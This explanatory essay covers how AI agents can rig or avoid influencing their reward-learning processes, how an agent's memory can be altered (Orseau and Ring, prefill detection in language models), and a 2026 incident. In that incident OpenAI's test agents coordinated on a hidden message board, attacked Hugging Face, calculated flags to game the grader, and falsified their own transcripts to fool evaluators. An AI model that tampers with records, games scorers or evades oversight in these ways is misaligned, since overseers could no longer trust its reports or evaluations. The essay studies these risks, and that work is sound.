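After the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the first environment or in one where the parents disagree. The average of 3/2 B − 1/2 D and 1/2 B + 1/2 D is B, as required, but 3/2 B − 1/2 D penalises medicine, and no parent ever recommended a goal that does so.

The theorem's matching uninfluenceable process has the same optimal policies as the original process, so the chess agent still makes the swap. To get this match, the modeller has to add environments in which how the coin lands depends on whether the agent made the swap.

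### The experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also put the child on a 4-by-3 grid and trained it by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Money is one square north of the start, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks neither parent stays evenly split between the two goals. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

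The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. The counterfactual agent's goal was the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her. This applies the policy counterfactual used for the concert robot. In the last two columns of the table, both agents are judged by the mother's answer.

| Prior | What the standard agent learned to do | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
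|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but banking becomes its goal only after she says it, so the agent makes a pointless trip. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to medicine. When all four combinations are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer.

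The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the mother's answer defines both its goal and the standard of success. The grid is also small enough to solve by hand, but the training adds evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will find these policies without anyone telling it to manipulate or avoid the questions.

### From a read-only list to a read-write list

An earlier definition, which Armstrong gave in *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, refers directly to the past. A learning process is initial-state determined if the history affects the goal only through what it reveals about the starting state:

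P(R | hₙ) = Σₛ P(s₀ = s | hₙ) · f(R | s)

A process is uninfluenceable if this holds in some POMDP counterfactually equivalent to the original. In the post's example, the agent can wait for a human to confirm its goal or pick a goal at random, and either action leads to each goal half the time. A process that learns only from the human is uninfluenceable, but one that also learns from the random pick is not. A modeller cannot make the second process uninfluenceable by supposing that the starting state fixed the random result and the human's answer together, so that the random pick "revealed" what the human wanted. That model differs on what the human would have said, so it is not counterfactually equivalent.

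Armstrong also compares an agent that looks up what is right on a read-only list, when it is unsure, with one that uses a list it can also write to. Asking a programmer is like using the writable list, because the agent can affect the answer. He regards the move from one kind of list to the other as a huge change that is easy to miss.

A change in what an agent can do can make its learning process riggable without changing the rule for reading the goal, so the problem is easy to miss. Suppose the owner's order is on a notepad, and the robot's goal is whatever the notepad contains when the robot checks it at time T. If no action can change the notepad, its contents at T are the same as at the start, so the process is initial-state determined. If the robot is then given an arm that can reach the notepad, or finds the password if the notepad is a file, the process becomes riggable, even though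 only the transition function has changed.

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to show that the wording of an instruction matters. "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable if the agent properly obeys it. "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to the message that would have been there had nobody turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. In the notepad example, a robot that must follow the original order has no reason to overwrite the notepad before reading it, because it would then have to guess what the order was.

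Designers may find it hard to make an agent adopt the goal they intended, because its past rewards also fit the conclusion that the reward signal itself was what mattered. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an AI may reach this conclusion later even if it had no chance to tamper with its reward mechanism during training.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a goal-learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while the agent is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to work out much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

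### If the values are not settled yet

All this assumes that there is a fact to find. The owner's order is such a fact, because the owner wrote it before the robot started, but there may be no such fact about what the owner values more broadly.

*Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. The first is whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars. Nobody knows, but the question has a definite answer. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Maradona scored an illegal goal with his hand and the referee allowed it. Someone who knew everything that happened on the pitch would still have to decide whether "won" is defined by the official result or by the rules of the game.

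Survey answers suggest that some values are more like the football question. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a survey of Americans from 1950. When the first question was whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. With the questions in reverse order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. A robot that chose the order of the questions could determine whether a majority supported the communist journalists. Drawing on research of this kind, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct preferences through interaction, so asking about a preference already intervenes in it.

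If so, a learning process that treats a person's values as part of the initial state is used to infer something that state doesn't fully contain. The strength of this objection depends on which values are at issue. The owner probably had a settled wish for a dry floor last night, but is much less likely to have had a settled view on how the world should look in a thousand years.

One reply is that a person's values are already implicit in how their brain works, even if they have never spelled them out. People would have no reason to care about the result of long reflection unless they already valued reflecting in that way. But the same brain may be open to several interpretations, so someone still has to choose one. *We don't know our own values* prompted a similar dispute over the idea that brains learn about "our values" as they learn about any other fact. One commenter, who had never eaten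 escamoles (edible ant larvae), expected to find out what they taste like by trying them, and asked, "If I like them, did I always like them?"

Another reply is to learn how people want to make up their minds, and then follow that procedure. The settled fact is then about the method instead of the values, so this works only as far as people have a settled view of the method. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that any way of resolving the unsettled parts is itself a value judgement. For example, if people have different values when drunk and when sober, they will probably be sober when they decide to respect their drunk values.

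A designer could also keep using a person's initial values and ignore later changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show what can go wrong. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more.

- If Bob's current preferences score each step, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one 100, so over more than two steps the best policy is to convert him.
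- If his final preferences score everything, converting him is best even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual training of chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it.
- If his initial preferences score everything, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned them, it keeps him one, and converts him back if he ever changes his mind.

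Using initial preferences is the closest of these to an uninfluenceable process. It prevents the system from gaining by choosing its own standard, but it doesn't prevent the system from influencing Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious accepts a policy only if every set of preferences Bob could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

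*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what a person wants while that person is still learning to act well, but it assumes the person has one fixed, true reward function.

### Re-scoring stored experience

Some training methods routinely revise the rewards recorded for past actions. An agent that learns from stored experience keeps a replay buffer of past steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and a reward. If the rewards come from a model that is still learning, the stored rewards go out of date.

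*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) is an early example of re-scoring. A teacher watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The system trains a reward model to predict these choices, uses the new model to recompute the reward of every step in the buffer, and then trains the agent on random samples from it. Earlier methods mostly avoided outdated rewards by learning only from fresh experience, which takes far more data. In a test with a simulated four-legged walker and 1,400 comparisons, re-scoring substantially improved performance because it kept the rewards for old and new steps on the same scale.

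A later action can therefore change the reward credited to an earlier one. Suppose the tank robot mopped a corner in its first week and the reward model gave this 0.2. In the third week it mops again, the teacher sees the clip and prefers it to the alternative, and the updated model gives mopping 0.8. The stored step from the first week now also has a reward of 0.8. What the robot did that week, and how clean it left the floor, are the same as before. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards also count towards the total credited to an earlier action. Re-scoring is different because it changes the reward for the earlier step itself.)

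This doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to manipulate the teacher. Lee and colleagues train the agent to do well according to the current reward model, and that objective doesn't reward actions for changing the model. An agent would have such a reason if it planned across several updates and cared about its score under the final model. Its learning process would then be riggable, like that of the robot that inspects the pipes first and edits the log later.

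*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), in which a language model supplies the preferences, also re-scores all stored steps whenever the reward model changes. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links later steps to earlier ones more directly. Its agents have several objectives, each weighted by its importance. One version of the method keeps the original steps in the buffer and adds copies with new weights, which favour the objectives on which the whole run did well. If a robot saves a lot of energy late in a run, a copy of an early step may get weights that favour saving energy.

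Other methods leave no room for this influence. In the experiments in *PrefMoE* (2026), the reward model labels a fixed set of past experience before the new agent starts training, so the agent can't affect the labels. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes standard GRPO, a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. Standard GRPO uses each attempt for one update and then discards it, so there is no old reward to revise. The paper proposes keeping attempts for longer, but with an age limit, because the model changes quickly and old attempts can destabilise training. *DyJR* (2026) also keeps a buffer with an age limit, but admits only answers that have passed a correctness check. If that check is fixed, a later answer can't change whether an earlier one was correct.

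## When the altered record is the agent's own memory

So far the tank robot has kept its own copy of the sensor reading, and only the manager's log could be altered. But the robot's copy is also stored on a physical device, and something else may be able to write to it. Suppose the sensor reads "spill", and a contractor changes the robot's stored reading to "no spill" before the robot consults it. This does not change s₁, but it gives the robot a false input. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly to that input and puts the probability of a spill at 0.045, whereas the reading it actually received would have given 0.79.

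A robot that allows for alteration should average over the histories that could have left it with its present memory, mₜ:

P(sₖ | mₜ) = Σₕ P(h | mₜ) · P(sₖ | h)

If the contractor overwrites every "spill" reading, this gives 0.3, the same as for the informed manager. But the robot can't check the record against what it remembers, as the manager can, because the record in doubt is its own memory.

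### True and counterfeit memories

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) asks whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that something had altered its memory. The paper starts from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans optimally. AIXI is separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can alter its memory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons.

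Orseau and Ring move the memory into the environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns the agent's entire next memory. This may be the old memory with a new action and observation added, or something else. The agent at first suspects nothing and treats whatever it finds there as its history. They then define four properties of a memory:

- **True:** at every step, the memory holds one action-observation pair for each step so far, and each new memory is the previous one with a pair added.
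- **Counterfeit:** the memory is not true.
- **Policy-consistent:** every stored action is the one the agent's policy would choose after the stored observations before it.
- **Watch-consistent:** the number of stored pairs equals the number of steps that have actually passed. An agent with a reliable clock could check this.

A "true" memory can still be wrong about the tank, since a faithful copy of a false alarm counts as true.

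Their first theorem is that an agent can prove some memories counterfeit. It reruns its own policy on the stored observations and looks for an action it would not have taken. Suppose the robot always mops after a "spill" reading and otherwise does nothing. If its memory contains "no spill, mopped", something has altered it. (The two written conditions for a true memory rule out only retroactive alteration. A memory that stored the wrong action from the start would satisfy them, so the proof also needs each new pair to contain the action the agent really took.)

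Passing this test proves little, because the contractor can also change "mopped" to "did nothing", and the robot then finds nothing wrong. The second theorem describes an environment that repeatedly alters the agent's memory in a way this test can't detect. The environment lets the agent act normally for N steps, cuts the memory back to about halfway through those steps, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. Every stored action still follows from the observations before it, because when an observation is changed, no stored action comes after it. With N = 4, an agent that has lived through 400 steps remembers about 200 of them, and the environment has altered its memory about 100 times.

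An environment that can alter the agent's memory can also extract more information from the agent than the agent can detect. For example, an interrogator could ask a question, note the answer, erase the agent's memory of the exchange and try a different question.

### Agents with a reliable clock

An agent with a clock could detect the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring next consider memories that are both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. They make three claims, which they support with arguments rather than proofs, and their conclusions depend on the agent's goal.

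A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever the next observation is the one it thought most likely. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can alter this agent's memory infinitely often without failing either test. Their argument uses two worlds, one where every observation is 0 and one where every observation is 1. In each, the agent makes only finitely many wrong predictions, and after the last of them a program can compute its actions. A third environment can therefore contain a list of the agent's early actions in both worlds and a program for the later ones. It begins like the all-0 world, then at every step replaces the agent's whole memory with the one it would have had in the other world. Each replacement passes both tests because it has the right length and the right actions.

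They make the same claim about a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI, which in some environments eventually stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. Adding exploration may not help, because to do well the agent must still collect reward for a growing share of the time, and the argument applies if the environment can predict when.

A knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that rule out as many possible environments as quickly as possible. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can alter this agent's memory more than finitely many times without failing one of the agent's tests. If the agent's actions were predictable, there could be a second environment that matched the real one after every predicted action and differed after any other. The agent would never tell the two apart, which contradicts an earlier result that it eventually learns its environment. Its actions are therefore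 unpredictable, and an environment that can't predict them can't write a convincing memory of them.

This third argument is the weakest. Orseau and Ring concede that an environment might systematically transform a genuine memory instead of inventing one. A forger who can't predict every action might still predict enough to make occasional changes. Even if the claim holds, it allows a finite number of alterations, and one is enough to hide a spill.

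All these tests assume that the agent's policy is deterministic and has stayed the same. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each action could have produced any sequence of actions, so no stored action can show whether its memory was altered. If the environment can also change the agent's code, an action that the current agent would not take may be one that an earlier version took.

### The same test in language models

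A language model's memory of a conversation is usually the text so far, and developers can insert words there that the model never wrote, a technique called prefilling. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice. They collected everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings of the question. They then inserted text favouring the opposite choice and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere.

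Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But models rarely mention such changes unprompted. When the researchers replaced earlier turns in ordinary conversations and asked models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the change.

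A model can also act on its real preference without recognising that its memory was altered. When the inserted text was a whole earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 28% of cases while still accepting the turn as its own.

The models did not strictly apply Orseau and Ring's test. A mismatch in writing style made detection more likely, while a mismatch in preference mainly made the model change course. In longer records of software-repair work, some models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, the testing software left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence. A forger who removed such clues would often get past these models. Consistent with this, inserted text that imitated a model's own answers was harder for that model to detect.

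Orseau and Ring left open how an agent with a random policy could check its history. One natural measure is the surprise of each stored action, −log π(a | h), which is high when the policy was unlikely to choose that action. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that language models track something similar. They gave five models their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured how uncertain each model was about the next word. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

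G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal representation of how unlikely the latest word was. A model uses a different mechanism to explicitly report that someone inserted text. Neither signal is proof, because a random policy sometimes takes unlikely actions and a skilled forger can choose likely ones.

### Policies defined on memory states

To avoid assuming perfect memory, a modeller can define the policy on memory states instead of histories. If M is the set of possible memory states, a deterministic policy is a function π: M → A, and a stochastic policy gives each action a a probability π(a | m) in memory state m. The memory, like the log, is then part of the present state.

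The proof that later actions can't change earlier states still holds when π(aₜ | mₜ) replaces π(aₜ | hₜ), because π(aₜ | mₜ) also sums to 1 over the possible actions. But the agent may get less reward, and its best policy may have to be random.

Orseau and Ring's third theorem shows how large the difference can be. With two actions, left and right, their environment works as follows:

1. At step 1, the agent earns 0 whatever it does, and its new memory contains only "0".
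2. At step 2, the environment notes which action the agent takes. The agent earns 0, and its memory is again "0".
3. From step 3 on, repeating the action from step 2 earns 0 and leaves the memory "0". The other action earns 1 and leaves the memory "1".

A deterministic agent has the memory "0" at step 2 and takes, say, left. At step 3 it has the same memory, so it takes left again, earns 0 and is back where it was. Its average reward is 0 for ever. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step avoids the noted action half the time, so its average approaches 1/2. (With n actions, this construction gives the random agent 1 − 1/n. The published proof has 1/n, which agrees only when n is 2.)

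Randomizing less evenly does better still. Suppose the agent takes left 90% of the time when its memory is "0" and always takes right when its memory is "1". It most likely took left at step 2, in which case it keeps failing until it happens to take right, and then earns 1 at every step. Including the 10% of cases where it took right at step 2, its long-run average is about 0.95.

The result depends on the agent being unable to tell step 3 from step 2. Tewolde and colleagues call this absentmindedness: an agent can pass through the same apparent situation twice without knowing it. An agent with its full history would take left at step 2, take right at step 3, and earn 1 from then on without randomising. They note that, in general, an agent with perfect recall in a POMDP never has a strict reason to randomise. The theorem is about deleting memories, since the environment in the proof erases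 everything but the latest result and never plants a false memory.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) uses the classic example of the absentminded driver to examine decisions made with imperfect recall. In one version, a driver can leave at any of three identical exits but can't remember how many have gone by. Leaving at the third earns 10, driving past all three earns 1, and leaving earlier earns nothing. Always continuing therefore earns 1, and always exiting earns 0. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the average payoff is c³ + 10c²(1 − c), which is highest at c = 20/27, where it is about 1.83.

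Planning also becomes harder. A computer can find the best strategy for a single agent with perfect recall in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree, but the problem is NP-hard when recall is imperfect, so no known method is fast in every case.

### An agent that expects alteration

Orseau and Ring also describe a modification-aware agent, which knows that the environment can change its memory. It doesn't know its past actions or how many steps have passed. It can influence its later memories only by influencing the environment. Its policy chooses each action based only on its current memory. The ideal policy is the one that maximizes expected total discounted utility, averaged over all possible environments.

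This definition doesn't tell the agent what to conclude from the memory it finds. For that it needs a prior over memory states, which must do several things at once. It has to give a probability to a memory without knowing the time, count every moment at which an environment might produce it, and keep the total finite. It must also show which environments are likely to have produced that memory. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose

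P(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σₜ γₜ, where the inner sum covers the times t at which environment q produces m.

Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, γₜ is a weight that shrinks over time, and Γ is the sum of these shrinking weights. An environment that always produces m contributes its full weight w_q. One that runs through all possible memories without repeating any contributes only w_q · γₜ/Γ, where t is the only time m appears. The shrinking weights favour early times, which Orseau and Ring accept because equal weights on infinitely many steps would have an infinite sum.

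Choosing actions well creates a circular problem, because the agent has to predict what it will do next, when it will have a new memory and won't know the present one. That future agent will have to consider every earlier memory that could have led to its own, and so on without end. AIXI avoids this problem because it knows its past. Orseau and Ring remove the circularity by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely, whatever policy might have produced them.

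Suppose the agent finds a memory of twenty 1s and considers two environments. One copies the agent's actions into its memory, and the other writes 1s whatever the agent does. Only one in 2²⁰ action sequences, about one in a million, produces this memory in the copying environment, while every sequence produces it in the other. The agent therefore strongly favours the environment that writes 1s, even if its policy is always to choose action 1, in which case the copying environment would also produce this memory. By averaging over all action sequences, the agent ignores the knowledge of its own policy that let it detect forgeries in the first theorem.

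Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities. The difficulty also appears when someone can copy agents. Suppose 100 tanks each have a robot, and 34 of the robots remember a "spill" reading. If the owner later duplicates each of those 34, then 68 of 134 robots remember one. The copying raises the chance that a randomly chosen robot remembers a "spill" reading from 34% to 51%, without altering any memory or tank. A robot that treats itself as a random member of the group needs to know about the copying to infer how often the sensors read "spill".

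A companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, puts the agent's code in the environment along with its memory. In the most extreme version, the environment also carries out the agent's computations. For any given agent, some environment then gives it no reward and gives every other agent the maximum. Wyeth and Hutter say this version seems to capture every problem of an agent that is part of its world, but makes so few assumptions that they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence.

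### Artifacts as memory

An alterable environment can also spare an agent from having to remember. As Martin and colleagues proved, an artifact such as a folded page corner lets an agent drop an earlier observation from its history. They state this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the full history H and the shortened history H′,

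I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

The proof removes from the history H the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees, which leaves a shorter history H′. H contains all the information H′ has about the next observation, plus whatever the removed observation adds to H′. The removed observation adds nothing, because the artifact is still in H′ and determines what that observation was. If a history has k artifacts and each guarantees a different observation, the proof can remove k observations in this way.

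Their experiments with fixed paths on a grid showed how much capacity this can save. The agent could see only the nine cells around it and received a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, a simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action earned a total reward of about 6,500. Without the path, the same learner earned about 180, and one four times its size earned about 1,900.

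A path that headed towards the goal and then veered off also helped some of these learners. Those with 400 weights per action earned about 9,100 with this path, while those with 576 weights earned about 7,800 without a path. They had evidently learned by trial and error how to use the path rather than just follow it, and even a misleading path can serve as a landmark if it stays in place. The misleading path gave no such advantage to the neural-network learners in the same study. None of these tests changed a path after the agent had learned to use it, so they don't show what would happen if someone altered it then.

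The theorem excludes forgery by definition, because an artifact must guarantee that the earlier observation occurred. The proof also assumes that the time of that observation is known. If the robot writes each reading on a whiteboard, it can safely delete its internal copy only if nothing else can change the board. Martin and colleagues leave open what can be proved for artifacts that give only partial information about the past.

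If the robot deleted its copy, it would also lose the ability to compare the two records and tell from a disagreement that something had changed. The test for actions the agent would not have taken relies on the same kind of redundancy, because a deterministic agent's actions follow from what it observed. An agent that stores only what it needs for prediction saves memory by removing this redundancy, but it also loses its means of noticing an alteration.

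## AI agents that tried to alter the transcripts of their own work

The software that runs an AI agent usually saves a transcript of the text the agent works from, including its instructions, its reasoning, the commands it has run and their output. Evaluators read the transcript to find out what the agent did. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a large number of agents on hacking tasks, and many of them looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts.

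### Why evaluators read transcripts

Most tests of AI agents report only whether the agent passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that this is not enough for a credible evaluation. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or copied the fix from the project's version history. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it.

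Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about agents that changed evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of how they had performed. The agents falsified the score without changing their performance. Someone who saw only the score would think they had done the task, but a reader of the transcript could find the edit.

Transcripts also reveal honest mistakes by test writers. τ-Bench Airline tests how an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including "correct" answers that contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also uses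 logs to check that an evaluation, a set of 40 hacking challenges, worked as intended.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need log analysis, though they don't claim it is sufficient. One objection is that nobody can read millions of words of logs, so evaluators use language models to read them, and those models make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps.

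One recommendation is to make sure the log includes every significant part of the agent's run, but a complete log can still be false. An agent scored on its transcript has a record-based reward, so it may gain by changing the transcript if it can.

### The flag that agents could not unsee

The fullest account of the July tests is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym for the tests. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it broke in. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified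 flaw, so some agents had impossible tasks.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

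The published description of ExploitGym includes a second check, on whether the agent used the intended flaw. The agents concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts, look for the first appearance of the flag and disqualify any agent that had obtained it improperly. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

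The board's slang for agents that had already seen a calculated flag was "poisoned". This seemed so serious because the imagined check would look at the flag's first appearance in the transcript. If the flag first appears at step 40, nothing the agent adds later can change that, so even a perfectly staged break-in at step 500 comes too late. The agent can move the first appearance only by changing the existing entry. An agent that has not yet seen the flag can still influence how the flag will first appear.

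The agents' responses differ in what they would have changed. The table adapts METR's own classification and adds the option of not looking.

| Response | What it would change | Could it hide an earlier sight of the flag? | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid seeing the calculated flag | What the agent does next | There would be nothing to hide | Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look |
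| Swap the target program for one that can be broken into | The present state of the target | No | Agents built such programs but never got one into place |
| Falsify entries as the software writes them | New entries | No | This worked in small tests |
| Change or delete earlier entries | Existing entries | Yes | No successful case |
| Interfere with the grading | How the scorer reads the record | Yes | Agents learned a little about the scorer but found no general way to fool it |

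Only the first response deals with the event itself, and it works only for an agent that hasn't yet seen the flag. A poisoned agent has already seen it, so it could hope to change only the evidence or how a scorer would read it.

Some agents were careful to keep their histories clean. In one exchange, an agent that had not seen its flag asked whether it could use a new method of falsifying entries to fake a success that looked legitimate. The method's developers said it could, but advised it to wait because the method was barely tested and a failed attempt might expose the agent to the flag. They suggested practising on something harmless first.

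### False entries and attempts at retroactive alteration

METR's researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, covering the great majority of the agents on the message board. At least 20% of these agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The estimate rose to around 50% under looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified.

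All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, and none was a retroactive alteration. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found no agent that had used the method on a large scale or to stage a successful break-in.

Unlike the tank robot, the agents also lost information by tampering, because they had no private copy of what they observed. They saw only what also went into the transcript, so an agent that replaced the output of a command received the false output itself. Its only evidence that the output was false was its own preparations for the replacement, which were visible earlier in the transcript. A careful reader could find these preparations, though METR says that they were often complicated enough for its automated searches to miss.

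Agents had less success altering records retroactively. They found some log files they could edit, and often did so. But a separate system recorded the transcripts that METR reviewed, so these edits didn't change them. Many agents suspected this. One reasoned that an outside scorer would probably still have the original but that "perhaps deletion helps", and decided to delete some files anyway.

The agents' computing environments occasionally crashed and restarted from an earlier point. This erased the latest part of the transcript, which the agents could not do themselves, and returned the agent's memory to its earlier state. An agent that saw the flag shortly before such a crash would not remember it, and its transcript would have no record of it. The agent would still have seen the flag, though, and any message it had posted about the flag would still be on the board.

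The belief that a bad record was permanent also affected what agents did next. The board needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and recruiters told poisoned agents that they had no score left to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". This reasoning makes sense if the reward depends on a record that the agent can't repair. A manager who cancels the tank robot's whole monthly bonus after one "spill" entry creates a similar problem, because the robot then earns nothing by preventing more spills that month.

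The agents eventually had trouble with their own records too, because anyone could post on the message board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Another agent responded by attaching a cryptographic signature to its messages so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose and together sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

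### Investigating with the same transcripts

The investigators had to read the agents' transcripts to find out whether agents had falsified them, a problem METR acknowledges. If an agent erased an entry and every sign of the erasure, the transcript would look untouched, so finding no such case is limited evidence that none occurred.

Finding no altered entries is stronger evidence that there were none if the search was likely to catch them. Suppose a reader initially gives a 10% chance that at least one agent altered an earlier entry. If the search would have caught this half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If the search could never have caught it, the chance stays at 10%. METR thinks its search was informative mainly because the tests it found were crude and far from an alteration that leaves no trace. If agents had been getting close to such an alteration,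 METR would have expected to find some cases in between.

METR also compared the transcripts with the board by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because most transcripts had small gaps, the dataset contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This comparison is good at revealing missing material, but it can't detect a falsified command unrelated to the board.

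OpenAI copied the second record, the message board, on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the system that hosted it, so they may have been able to edit it first. METR thinks it unlikely that they edited it in any way that matters, because earlier attempts to delete messages had failed and the agents had little reason to try. METR could not check this because it did not have the transcripts from that day.

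Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators relied for most of the reading on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that these AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". METR did not notice any analyst lying, but is not confident that it would have.

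### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' theory about the scorer a "failed metagame". The agents reasoned incorrectly about how the test would score them, so some kept hacking for days when they already had the correct flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to make the evaluator think they had not cheated, and that they were very explicit about this in their reasoning.

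OpenAI says the tampering did not affect the records its automated graders reviewed, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*. The company also reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". OpenAI did not respond when the newspaper asked whether this meant there had been some attempts.

The statement about graders and METR's finding that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries can both be true, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym never used a grader that checked transcripts for the intended flaw. For the same reason, the statement offers little reassurance about tests that do use one. Such a grader would also have encountered the false outputs if it had read the transcripts that METR read. It is unknown whether they would have misled it, since the examples METR found were too crude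 to fool anyone.

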